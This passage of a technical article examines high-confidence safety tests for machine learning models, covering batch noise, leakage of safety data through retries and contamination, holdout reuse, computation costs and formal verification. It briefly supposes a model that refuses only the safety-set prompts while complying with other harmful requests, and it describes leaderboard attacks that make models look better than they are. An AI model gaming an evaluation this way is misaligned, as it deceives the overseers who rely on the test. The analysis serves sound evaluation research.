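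With a single data set, the error in the constraint depends on the complexity of the network. Adding a separate validation set makes the error depend instead on the size of that set and the number of constraints, because the validation data affect the network only through the multipliers. One of the algorithms by Cotter and colleagues makes this restriction exact by allowing only a finite grid of multiplier values. The training data determine one network for each value, so the validation data affect only which network is selected from a fixed list.

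The union bound then works well. With 100 networks, 11,850 validation points and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is only 0.018.

The theory assumes that training can find a nearly optimal network for each multiplier value, which nobody can guarantee for deep learning. A version without this assumption requires strongly convex losses, which also excludes deep networks. Both versions return a random mixture of models. In the three-model example, an equal mixture of A and B has an average violation rate of 10% and an average loss of 2.0, which is better than C, but half of the draws produce model A, which breaks the limit. Cotter and colleagues ran their experiments with simpler algorithms without guarantees, and report that separate data still improved how well the constraints held on new examples.

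A validation set can reveal that a network has memorised its training points, but raising λ in response may not correct this. In the example with no training errors, the error rate on the validation set would be about 12%, so λ would rise. But λ multiplies a penalty computed from the training set, and if that penalty is already zero, increasing λ has no effect. Training would then need to stop earlier or use a model that fits the data less closely.

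### Noise from small batches

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small samples that change at every step. In the facial recognition example, each batch contains 237 images, while the safety set contains 11,850. An average over one batch therefore has about seven times the sampling error of an average over the safety set.

Suppose candidate selection uses only the current batch to predict the test's result for a 10% limit. A network with a true violation rate of 12% would seem likely to pass on about 4 of every 50 batches, even if the prediction doubles the interval calculated from the safety set's size. The algorithm could then keep the network from one of those steps because of a chance result. HC-RLHF's formula avoids this but can be far too cautious. Applied to a single batch of 237 points with δ = 0.05, it allows at most 6 violations. A network with a true rate of 8% averages 19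 violations per batch, yet it would almost certainly pass a test with 11,850 points. HC-RLHF itself uses running estimates of the mean and variance, which are less noisy than a single batch but include scores from earlier versions of the model.

Some batch estimates are also biased, so averaging over many batches doesn't give the right answer. The facial recognition example requires the accuracy for one gender to be at least 80% of the accuracy for the other. If a network is 90% accurate for both men and women, the true ratio is 1. But in a batch with 118 of each, the network will usually be slightly more accurate for one group by chance, and the constraint always divides the lower accuracy by the higher. The average ratio over many batches is about 0.97, so a fair network looks slightly unfair. The bias is larger with smaller batches.

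The bias in standard deviations makes rare harms look less serious. With a violation rate of 1%, about 53% of 64-point batches contain no violations and so have a standard deviation of zero. The true standard deviation is about 0.10, but the average over batches is 0.067. A predicted bound that uses the batch value is therefore too low on average, and inflation multiplies the same underestimate. Computing the gradient of the standard deviation also requires dividing by the standard deviation, so the gradient can become unstable or undefined when a batch has little variation. The Seldonian Toolkit returns NSF if a calculation during training produces an infinite or undefined number.

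A batch may also contain too few members of a group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, about 9% of batches with 237 points have no members of that group, so the group's accuracy is undefined. Most other batches have only a few. With two members, the accuracy can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and a single error can change the gradient sharply. The toolkit checks whether each batch is usable, but this doesn't add data on the small group. Drawing a fixed number of people from each group can help, as long as the loss weights each group correctly.

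### What happens to the guarantee?

These faults do not affect the validity of the safety test, which does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate, but they make the algorithm return NSF more often. In the facial recognition trials, every run with the three smallest amounts of data returned NSF.

Better candidate selection can still make the returned networks more likely to be safe. Suppose the algorithm uses an exact binomial test with 1,000 safety points and a 10% limit. In 90% of runs, it proposes a network just over the limit, which passes about 5% of the time. In the other 10%, it proposes one with a true rate of 8%, which passes about 70% of the time. The algorithm then returns an unsafe network in 4.5% of runs and a safe one in 7%, so about 39% of the networks it returns break the constraint. If only 10% of the proposals were unsafe, that share would be less than 1%.

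## How does information from the safety data leak into the model?

Information leaks when someone uses a result on the safety data to decide what to train or test next, or when the safety data end up in the training data. Either way, the guarantee no longer holds, because its proof requires the safety data to be independent of the model being tested. In an extreme case, a network could learn to refuse the 1,000 prompts in the safety set and comply with every other harmful request. It would pass with no violations, and the exact binomial bound would put its violation rate at no more than 0.3%.

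### Common routes

Retraining after NSF is the most tempting way to leak information from the safety data. A developer whose model fails after a long training run will want to change something, train again and repeat the test on the same safety data. The new model then depends on those data, even if the developer learned only that the old one failed. Luo and colleagues rule this out for FRG, their algorithm for fair representations, which returns NSF after a failure and doesn't test a second model.

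Information from the safety data can also leak through the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each gradient step. Developers usually choose them by trying several values and comparing the results on a holdout set, meaning data kept out of training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give this as a prominent example of how researchers overfit to a holdout set. Their other examples include checking when to stop training and any decision an analyst makes after looking at the results. Luo and colleagues tuned FRG on additional data sets and kept the same settings for other training sets of the same size. This protects the final test as long as the additional data sets share no records with the test data.

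A developer may also read the harmful answers from a failed test and write training examples to correct them. This leaks much more information than the test result alone, because the new examples can closely resemble individual safety prompts.

Information from the safety data can also reach the language model through a cost model. HC-RLHF, the algorithm by Chittepu and colleagues, uses the same cost model to train the language model and to score it in the safety test. It splits the prompts into candidate and safety data but takes the cost model as given, and the proof treats the cost model as fixed. If the cost model were trained on human judgments about the safety prompts, its scores on them could differ systematically from its scores on new prompts, and the language model would have been trained against that cost model. Splitting the prompts before training the cost model avoids this problem.

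Large language models learn from web text. If someone has published the safety prompts online, a model may have trained on them before its developer runs any test.

### The price of trying again

Suppose a developer trains twenty models that are all slightly over the limit and tests each one on fresh safety data, with δ = 0.05. The probability that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

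Even five tests, each with a 5% error rate and fresh data, give a 23% chance of at least one error. Fresh data make each test valid, but the chance of an error still grows with the number of tests. If all twenty tests use the same safety data, that chance can be anywhere from 5%, if the models are identical, to 100% in the worst case.

The union bound fixes this by giving each of the twenty tests a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At 1,000 safety points, this raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.039 to 0.055, and doubling the number of points brings it back to 0.039. Without the extra points, a good model can become much less likely to pass. With a limit of 10%, the exact binomial test allows at most 73 violations in 1,000 points instead of 84, so a model with a true violation rate of 8% passes any one test about 23% of the time instead of 70%.

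The same approach can cover the choice of when to stop training. The facial recognition example takes 2,000 gradient steps and has 11,850 safety points. A bound that covers the network after every step has a margin of 0.021 instead of 0.011, provided the safety data don't influence the steps themselves.

The developer must fix in advance either the number of attempts or a rule for dividing δ among them. One rule gives attempt j a share of δ/(j(j + 1)). It works for any number of attempts because the shares never add up to more than δ. The Hoeffding margin at 1,000 points is then 0.043 for the first attempt and 0.067 for the twentieth.

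### Why pass or fail reveals so little

The union bound applies to a list of models fixed before anyone looks at the safety data. Retries may seem to break this condition, since the developer designs the second model after learning that the first one failed.

A developer who makes up to twenty attempts can safely divide δ by twenty, provided they learn only whether each model passed or failed and stop at the first pass. A second attempt then happens only after one failure and a third only after two, so there is just one possible history before each attempt. This means that the candidate data, the random numbers used in training and the developer's way of making decisions determine a list of twenty models, in the order the developer would try them. The safety data affect only how far down the list the developer gets, so the correction has to cover only those twenty models.

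Dwork and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an earlier analysis of the data can produce N different messages, and for each message, fixed in advance, the next analysis goes wrong with probability at most β. If the next analysis depends on the message actually received, that probability is at most Nβ. The bound on the harm from a leak therefore grows in proportion to the number of different things the developer could have learned.

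The table shows this for twenty tests on the same 1,000 points, with δ divided among all the models the developer could have reached under some history.

| What the developer learns | Models to cover | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 0.055 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the second pass | 210 | 0.065 |
| Pass or fail, always running all twenty tests | About 1 million | 0.092 |
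| The exact number of violations each time | About 10^57 | 0.26 |

A developer might keep testing after a pass to look for a more useful model. Allowing one extra pass increases the required margin only slightly, because most histories still consist almost entirely of failures. SparseValidate, a procedure by Dwork and colleagues, relies on this by limiting how often the rarer of the two answers may occur. Reporting exact counts requires a much larger margin, since each test then has 1,001 possible results. With a margin of 0.26, even a model with no observed violations would fail a limit of 10%.

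### What can someone do with exact scores?

The errors that these large margins guard against can occur in practice. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote combines the small advantages that the kept lists have on the hidden labels. After k submissions against n hidden labels, the false improvement is proportional to √(k/n). With 400 submissions against 4,000 labels, the combined list should score about 57%, although its true accuracy on new data is 50%.

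The same thing can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

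A developer who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps each one that lowers the violation rate on the safety data does much the same thing.

### Mechanisms for reusing a holdout set

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout proposed by Dwork and colleagues, answers questions about scores while revealing as little as possible. For each model, it compares the average score on the training data with the average on the holdout set:

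1. If the difference is below a threshold, to which the procedure adds random noise, it returns the training average, which the developer already knows.
2. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy: replacing any one data point barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore learns about the population but very little about the sample. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of hypotheses that overfit can grow only quadratically. This matters for a network that memorises its training data, because nearly every question about it would count towards this limit. The theorem also allows an estimate from another source in place of the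 training average, so a separate validation set could reduce the problem.

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new error rate only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η, and otherwise repeats the old one. An error rate can't improve by η more than about 1/η times, so the number of possible sequences of displayed scores grows slowly even over many submissions. The guarantee covers only the error rate of the best model so far. The error of this estimate shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed also rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several teams in one company that share a safety set would have the same problem.

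The next table shows how many data points each approach needs for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The figures for the Ladder and Thresholdout use the constants in the published theorems, and the others use Hoeffding's inequality.

| Procedure | 20 tests | 1 million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One set, pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,200 | 3,400 |
| A fresh set for every test | 24,000 | 3.4 billion |
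| One set, exact scores | 41,000 | 4.4 billion |
| The Ladder | 240,000 | 540,000 |
| Thresholdout, per unit of budget | 4.5 million | 11 million |

For twenty attempts, the two special mechanisms are a poor choice. They are worthwhile only when there are very many tests and the developer needs to see scores. By this calculation, revealing exact scores from a single set requires more data than giving every test a fresh set.

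The theorems may require more data than is necessary. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with a holdout set of only 10,000 points. But Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, and they say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. A developer who copies the experimental settings has encouraging evidence that Thresholdout will prevent overfitting, but no guarantee at a chosen δ.

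### Adding data to an unfinished test

After a narrow failure, a developer may keep the same model and collect more safety data. With an ordinary test, this also counts as a retry. If an unsafe model is exactly at the limit and the developer repeats a 5% test after each of five equal batches of data, the model passes at least one of the tests about 13% of the time.

The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoids this problem because it remains valid even if the developer checks the wealth after every point. The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the model is unsafe. In the running example, it was 10.7 after 1,000 points, short of the 20 required. If violations continued at 8%, it would reach 20 after about 260 more points, and the developer would not need to correct for having looked at the first 1,000.

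The wealth must restart at 1 for each new model. If the developer retrains halfway through and keeps the same wealth, reaching 20 is evidence that at least one of the models was safe, but it might have been the old one. Each new model also needs its own share of δ, so with twenty planned attempts the target rises from 20 to 400. A model with a violation rate of 8% would reach that target after about 2,500 points.

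### Why reuse sometimes does little harm

Despite the theory, people have reused test sets many times without obvious damage. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. The 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and a public leaderboard scored them on 3,600 photos. Another 8,400 photos determined the final ranking. If the teams had overfitted to the public photos, their public scores would have been better than their final ones. Among the 50 leading submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, by an amount consistent with chance.

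Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a holdout set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. The leading submissions in this competition also tended to make mistakes on the same photos. Testing many similar models amounts to far fewer independent attempts, as does testing neighbouring steps of a training run.

This evidence comes from one competition, in which Kaggle also limited how often teams could submit. It is reassuring for rankings, but a safety test must establish whether a model meets an absolute limit. If reuse made every model look one percentage point better, the ranking would stay the same, but a model with a true violation rate of 10.5% could appear to fall below a limit of 10%. A history of harmless reuse also doesn't provide a value of δ.

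### When the test is in the training text

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training text, is harder to correct for than a retry. A retry leaks one bit of information, but pretraining can leak the whole prompt, possibly with a good answer. With contamination, there is no short list of models among which to divide δ, so the only bounds that would still apply are those for training data, which are far too loose for a test of this size.

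Suppose a model breaks the rule on 12% of new prompts but on only 2% of prompts it has already seen. The limit is 10%, and the developer uses the exact binomial test with 1,000 safety prompts. If none of the prompts were in the training text, the model would pass in fewer than one run in a thousand. If 30% of them were, the expected violation rate in the test would be

0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 2% = 9%

and the model would pass about 27% of the time. With 10,000 prompts and the same level of contamination, it would pass about 96% of the time. More data reduce the random error but leave the bias unchanged, so a larger test is more likely to certify the unsafe model.

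Searching the training text for copies of the prompts helps, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Prompts written after the model's training ended are safer, as long as they still represent the requests the model will receive. Keeping the prompts private also works, but if someone sends them to a model whose provider stores queries and later trains on them, they are no longer safe to use for that provider's next model.

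### Can people label fresh data for every attempt?

Whether safety data can be reused depends on what the labels describe. In a facial recognition data set, each label belongs to a photo, so the same labels can be used to test any number of networks. Collecting new safety data for every attempt would multiply the labelling cost, so it is attractive to reuse the same data and divide δ among the attempts.

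People usually judge a language model's answers, and each new model produces new answers. Reusing the prompts therefore saves the work of collecting them but doesn't reduce the number of judgments. Twenty attempts with 2,000 prompts each would require 40,000 judgments. At one minute per judgment, this is about 670 hours of work, or four months for one full-time person. A large company could afford this if ordinary workers can recognise the harm. If each judgment cost as much as one of the expert-labelled contracts mentioned earlier, about $3,900, the total would be almost $160 million.

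When people judge every answer, fresh prompts may add little to the total cost. A developer with many users can draw them from recent queries, although prompts that only a specialist can write, such as realistic requests about dangerous pathogens, remain expensive. If a cost model scores the answers instead, judgments cost almost nothing and the supply of prompts becomes the limiting factor. Chittepu and colleagues used 4,000 safety prompts for one test. Twenty fresh sets of that size would require 80,000 prompts, more than the 72,000 samples in the training set of their larger experiment.

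Developers can avoid most of these problems by retrying on candidate data. They can set aside part of those data as a practice test and use it as often as they like, though selection bias will make the results too optimistic. They then use the real safety data for one or two attempts. For example, a developer could assign 0.04 of a total δ of 0.05 to the first attempt and keep 0.01 for one retry. With 1,000 data points, the Hoeffding margins would be 0.040 and 0.048.

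## What does certification cost in computation?

The safety test takes little computation compared with training, because it only runs a finished model on the safety data. Training under a constraint takes more computation than ordinary training, and a developer who gets NSF and tries again has to repeat it. If people have to judge the answers, paying them can cost far more than the computation.

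### What does the safety test cost?

A forward pass runs a network from input to output. In a language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with p parameters needs roughly 2p operations per token. If a model with 3 billion parameters writes 500 tokens in response to each of 4,000 safety prompts, the test takes

4,000 × 500 × 2 × 3 billion = 1.2 × 10^16 operations

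This figure leaves out processing the prompts and comparing tokens with one another, which add little when the texts are short. A cost model of the same size doubles the figure because it must process every answer. Calculating the bound from the 4,000 scores adds a negligible amount.

Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affects the loss. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training needs about 6p operations per token. Training the same model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^22 operations, 1.5 million times as many as the test.

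Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, since developers have tried these constraints on language models at that stage. In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues' method, the model generates an answer and three other networks process it: a reward model that scores helpfulness, the cost model, and a copy of the original model used to keep the new one from drifting too far. If all four have p = 3 billion parameters, each token takes 14p operations: 2p to generate it, 6p for the three other networks to process it, and 6p for the update. The table assumes one pass through 72,000 prompts and a processor that performs 10^14 operations per second, a modest rate for a current data-centre GPU.

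| Task for a model with 3 billion parameters | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 4,000 responses for the safety test | 1.2 × 10^16 | 2 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on 72,000 prompts with a cost model | 1.5 × 10^18 | 4 hours |
| Generating 3 million responses for the safety test | 9 × 10^18 | 25 hours |
| Training from scratch on a trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 6 years |

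Real times would be longer, especially for generation, because a model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the processor idle. The 3 million responses a developer needs to certify a harm rate below one in a million take about six times as many operations as the fine-tuning run, but only 0.05% as many as the original training. A large company could easily run this much computation. But if people judged the responses at one minute each, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time person.

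The test needs the same number of responses whatever the size of the model, but a larger network needs more operations per token, so the total computation grows in proportion to model size.

### Why is NSF expensive?

If the result is NSF, a developer who wants another candidate has to repeat the training. In the example above, that takes another 1.5 × 10^18 operations. The extra attempt also uses a share of δ.

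A larger safety test can often avoid this with less computation. With a 10% limit and the exact binomial test, the earlier model with a true violation rate of 8% passes about 70% of the time on 1,000 safety points, but more than 99% of the time on 4,000. Generating and scoring the extra 3,000 responses takes about 1% as much computation as another fine-tuning run. The developer has to choose the larger size before the test, and must have enough prompts and some way to judge the answers. A larger test can't help if the model's true violation rate is above the limit.

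### What do constraints add to training?

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* of its Engine, the library that runs the algorithm, describes gradient descent with a separate multiplier and predicted bound for each constraint. The extra computation depends on how much work the constraints can share. If five constraints all concern a classifier's errors, one forward pass on a batch gives the predictions for all of them, and one backward pass can handle the combined loss. Software that calculated the objective and each constraint separately would need six forward and backward passes instead of one.

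Constraints can also require larger batches to reduce the noise in the predicted bound. The Seldonian Toolkit's facial recognition example uses batches of 237 images for the constrained network and 100 for the unconstrained one, so each constrained step processes more than twice as many images. A batch needs about 1,000 images to include, on average, ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

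Some constraints require another network. The cost model in HC-RLHF accounts for 2p of the 14p operations per token, so the constraint adds about 17% to the computation in each training step. Someone also has to train the cost model on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as more harmful. With 72,000 pairs of 500-token answers, this would take about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, nearly as many as the fine-tuning run, although the developer can reuse the cost model in later runs. FRG, the algorithm for fair representations, updates an adversary one to ten times per step, which adds between 10% and 100% to the computation if each update takes a tenth as many operations as a step of the main network.

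Memory can be as much of a constraint as the number of operations. A network with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training needs more memory on top of that. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for this kind of fine-tuning, needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic, which predicts future scores. Chittepu and colleagues avoid some of this memory use by basing their method on REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't need a critic.

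Generating answers during training takes a lot of computation for a different reason. A classifier can use the same images at every step, but a limit on a language model's answers applies to the answers the current model would give. Each update changes the model, so training has to keep generating new answers.

All of this takes little computation compared with the original black-box approach. UMass used Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time and needs at least one direction per parameter, and the facial recognition network has 147,682 parameters. Even with a single evaluation per direction, one cycle would run the network on all 11,850 candidate images 147,682 times. That is about 1,200 times as much computation as the example's entire run of 2,000 gradient steps.

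### Can the constraint apply to the last layer only?

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* proposes to train most of the network without constraints and apply them only at the end. It calls the last layer the head and everything before it the body. The procedure for the facial recognition example is:

1. Shuffle the 23,700 images and split them into two halves.
2. Train the full network on the first half in the ordinary way, for accuracy alone.
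3. Remove the head and keep the trained body.
4. Run all the images through the body once and save its 256 outputs for each image. These are called latent features.
5. Give the latent features to the Seldonian algorithm as its data, with an untrained head as its model. The first half serves as candidate data and the second half as safety data.

The constraint still requires the ratio of the two genders' accuracies to be at least 0.8. The unconstrained network classified 86% of the second half correctly. Training the new head under the constraint took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, and the result passed the safety test.

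This is fast because the body runs only once per image. The full network needs about 8.8 million operations per image, counted from the code, while the head needs about 1,000. The head can therefore process all 11,850 candidate images at each of its 1,200 steps, which also removes the batch noise that makes constrained training unreliable.

The ten seconds don't include training the body. Ordinary training and calculating the latent features account for about 99% of the total operations. The proposal therefore adds the constraint with little extra computation, but doesn't reduce the computation needed to train a deep network. It is most useful when a developer wants to try several constraints or settings on the candidate data, since each new trial takes seconds.

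The head in the tutorial's code has 514 parameters, because each of its two outputs has 256 weights and a bias. The tutorial gives the number as 256, but its total of 147,682 for the full network includes all 514. The head is therefore 0.35% of the network instead of the stated 0.2%, which makes no practical difference to the argument.

### Is the last layer enough?

The proposal rests on the Seldonian Toolkit's conjecture that only the last layers of a network need to be trained with the constraint. In a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the first layers might detect edges, and later ones might detect coat patterns and whiskers. These features seem equally useful with or without a fairness constraint, and only the last layers combine them into a decision. If the conjecture is right, the extra computation the constraint requires stays roughly constant however deep the network is.

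The conjecture fails if the body has discarded information that the constraint requires. Suppose a body trained mostly on men's faces gives similar features to many women and men. No last layer can then classify those women much better. The last layer may still satisfy the constraint by classifying the men worse, which makes the accuracies similar without helping anyone. According to the tutorial, the last layer may not always be enough, and the best place to divide the network probably depends on the problem. A bad division leads to more NSF results or a less accurate model but doesn't affect the guarantee.

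The procedure also adds to the selection bias, because the body has already trained on the candidate images. A developer could avoid this by splitting the candidate data again, with one part for the body and another for the head, or by using a body that someone else trained on other images.

For language models, the saving largely disappears. Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so changing the last layer changes both the tokens and the features for the rest of the answer. The developer therefore can't save the features and reuse them, but has to run the whole network for every new set of answers.

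### What does the experiment show?

The tutorial originally included plots comparing three models: the network with a constrained head, the full network trained under the constraint, and the full network trained without it. In the plots, the constrained head performed as well as the full constrained network and never broke the limit in ten trials at each of six data sizes. This section is now greyed out and has a disclaimer. It explains that the constrained head's body had already trained on a large amount of data that the plots did not count, while the other models started with none. At the smallest size, for example, each algorithm received about 24 images, but the constrained head also had a body trained on 11,850. According to the disclaimer, the experiments are being repeated with a fairer comparison. The tutorial's introduction and summary still claim equal performance, but without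 the plots, the evidence is one run that passed its safety test.

Judging by the code, the repeated trials also break the tutorial's own rule that no safety data may come from the images that trained the body. The disclaimer doesn't mention this problem. The tutorial's single run follows the rule, but the repeated trials use a setting called "resample". According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* of its experiments library, this setting draws a new data set from the whole original one, with replacement, for every trial. Half of the original images trained the body, so on average they would make up about half of the safety data in each trial.

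The trials treated the 23,700 original images as the whole population and measured each model's true accuracy on them. For a fixed body, random draws from that population give a valid test of how the model behaves on those images, but the result doesn't carry over to new faces. Suppose the model is 98% accurate for both men and women on images the body was trained on, but 95% accurate for men and 75% for women on new ones. The ratio on new faces is 0.79, below the limit of 0.8. On an even mixture of training and new images, the accuracies are 96.5% and 86.5%, so the ratio is 0.90 and the model would easily pass.

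Even the single run has a smaller flaw, because the code calculates the features in batches of 100 without switching the body out of training mode. In that mode, batch normalisation rescales each image's values using the average and spread of its batch. The features of one face therefore depend on the other 99, so the safety points aren't fully independent. A system that received faces one at a time would also compute different features. Switching the body to evaluation mode before step 4 would fix this.

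### How does formal verification differ?

A safety test limits how often a model fails on average, and the limit itself can be wrong with probability δ. Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a region, with no error probability δ. For example, it might prove that the network gives the same answer for every version of a photo in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers any rare trigger inside the region, whereas a random sample would probably miss it.

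Verifiers often start with the same interval arithmetic that Giguere used for fairness constraints. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output max(0, x). Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, because the units are never positive at the same time. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, a verifier can split the problem by the sign of x, a method called branch and bound. If x is positive or zero, the second unit is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is 0 and y is again at most 1.

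If n of a network's units could be either on or off within the region, there are up to 2^n cases. For 300 such units, that is about 10^90. The facial recognition network has 58,048 ReLUs. In a small region, most of them are always on or always off, and good bounds can settle many cases at once. Larger networks and larger regions usually leave more units undecided.

Theory also gives us reason to expect hard cases, because ReLU networks can represent any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". Extra units can check that the inputs are 0 or 1. Proving that such a network never outputs 1 means proving that nothing satisfies the formula, and every known algorithm for that problem takes exponentially long on some formulas.

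### What can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the latest results for seven tools. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The time limits for the problems in each set added up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time earned none. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bound calculations on a GPU.

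The problems included ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. At least four tools attempted the VGG-16 problems, though they may not have finished every proof, and each proof covers only one limited region. One of the tools, NNV, also offers a method based on conformal prediction. Kaulen and colleagues report that this method can scale better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

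The same trade-off appears in work that builds the proof into training. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train a network V to certify that a randomly moving system will probably reach its goal before it enters an unsafe state. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least some number β at every unsafe state, and its expected value must fall as the system moves. If V is also never negative, the chance of success is at least 1 − 1/β, or 95% for β = 20.

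These conditions have to hold at every state, so the first method from Kong and colleagues divides the state space into cells and bounds V on each one. With 100 divisions per dimension, five dimensions give 10 billion cells and ten give 10^20. The method refines only the cells that need it, but still reaches a practical limit at around five dimensions. Their second method checks randomly sampled states and trains only the last layer. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a standard linear program can find suitable weights even with many samples. This works in at least ten dimensions, but the guarantee now has a failure probability, and the conditions may fail in a small part of the space.

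Dimensions here are the numbers that describe the system's state, so they don't translate directly into parameters. Still, the scale is very different for a chatbot, which has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens if its vocabulary is 50,000 tokens. A verifier would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has. A safety test needs only a sample of prompts and a judgment of each answer. Hoag and colleagues make a similar contrast with proof assistants, programs that help people prove properties of ordinary software but require a lot of manual work. The methods that automate this work don't apply directly to machine learning models.

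For an image classifier, a developer can combine the two approaches. For each safety image, the verifier tries to prove that small changes won't alter the answer, and every image without a proof counts as a violation. The exact binomial bound then limits the share of new images for which the proof would fail. If each proof took 3.6 minutes, one of the example time limits in the competition's rules, the 11,850 safety images in the facial recognition example would take about 30 days on one machine. The ordinary safety test on the same images needs about 10^11 operations, which a GPU can finish in less than a second.

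## What happened when these methods were tried on deep networks?

In three experiments with deep networks, constrained algorithms rarely or never returned a model that broke its limit, and the models they returned were still useful. The first experiment trained networks to classify faces, the second trained them to encode personal records for other programs to use, and the third fine-tuned language models. The results are encouraging, but the first two experiments had too few runs to confirm the promised failure rate. In the third, every model passed the safety test, probably by a wide margin, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. Thomas and Hoag worked on all three, so none is an independent check.

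### Classifying faces

The facial recognition network from earlier sections comes from UMass' *Gender bias in facial recognition*, which trains it to classify small greyscale photos as male or female. The constraint compares the accuracy A for the two genders, with δ = 0.05:

min( A_men / A_women, A_women / A_men ) ≥ 0.8

Researchers at UMass ran 40 trials at each of 15 data sizes, from about 24 photos to 23,700. They used half of the photos in each trial as safety data. The algorithm needed about 10,000 photos before it returned a network in every trial. None of the returned networks broke the limit. With enough data, they were about 4 percentage points less accurate than the same network trained without the constraint. The unconstrained network often broke the limit, and more data did not make it fairer.

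As in the last-layer trials, the researchers drew each trial's data from the same population of 23,700 photos on which they measured every network. At the largest data size, a network's candidate data contained about 39% of the photos later used to evaluate it.

The results are therefore a poor guide to performance on new faces if the network memorises. Suppose a network is right about every photo it trained on, but about only 90% of new men and 70% of new women. Its ratio is 0.78 on new faces but about 0.87 on the 23,700 photos, so it would almost certainly pass the safety test and be counted as a success in the evaluation. A stricter experiment would set aside some photos from the start and use them only to measure the finished networks.

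The comparison with the unconstrained network is also weakened by an apparent difference in training. At the largest data size, the constrained network took 1,200 steps with 237 photos each, or 24 passes over its candidate data. The settings in the published code suggest that the unconstrained network made only about four passes over its data. More training could have made it more accurate, and memorising more photos could have made it look fairer. The 4-point difference and the frequent violations may therefore partly reflect the amount of training. UMass also notes that it did not tune the settings rigorously, and that tuning could narrow the difference.

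### Why did the face network need 10,000 photos?

The confidence bound alone does not explain why the algorithm needed so many photos. In a related tutorial from the toolkit, the unconstrained network was 86% accurate. Suppose that a network has this accuracy for both genders on the safety data. Each group's accuracy needs an interval, and the lowest ratio that the two intervals allow must be at least 0.8. If ε is the margin on each side, the condition is

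(0.86 − ε) / (0.86 + ε) ≥ 0.8

which holds for ε up to about 0.096. Dividing δ between two groups and two sides leaves 0.0125 for each, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

ε = √( ln(1/0.0125) / 2m )

and the network passes with m = 240 photos per group. That is 480 safety photos, or 960 photos in total. With t intervals, about 70 per group would be enough.

At the three smallest data sizes, with at most 32 safety photos, the bound was too loose for a network like this. But at about 9,000 photos, each group has roughly 2,200 safety photos, and even Hoeffding's inequality would certify a ratio of 0.93 for the network above. A t test would reject only networks with an observed ratio below about 0.84. Some trials around this size must therefore have produced much less equal networks or failed to find any candidate that seemed likely to pass.

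Memorisation is a plausible cause. The number of gradient steps was 1,200 or slightly more at every data size, so a network with fewer photos trained on each one more often. A network that has memorised its candidate photos has an accuracy ratio of 1 on them, even if its ratio on other faces is different. UMass did not report how many failures came from memorisation and how many from training that never found a fair network. Recording the predicted and actual test results for each trial would have distinguished the two causes.

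### Fair representations

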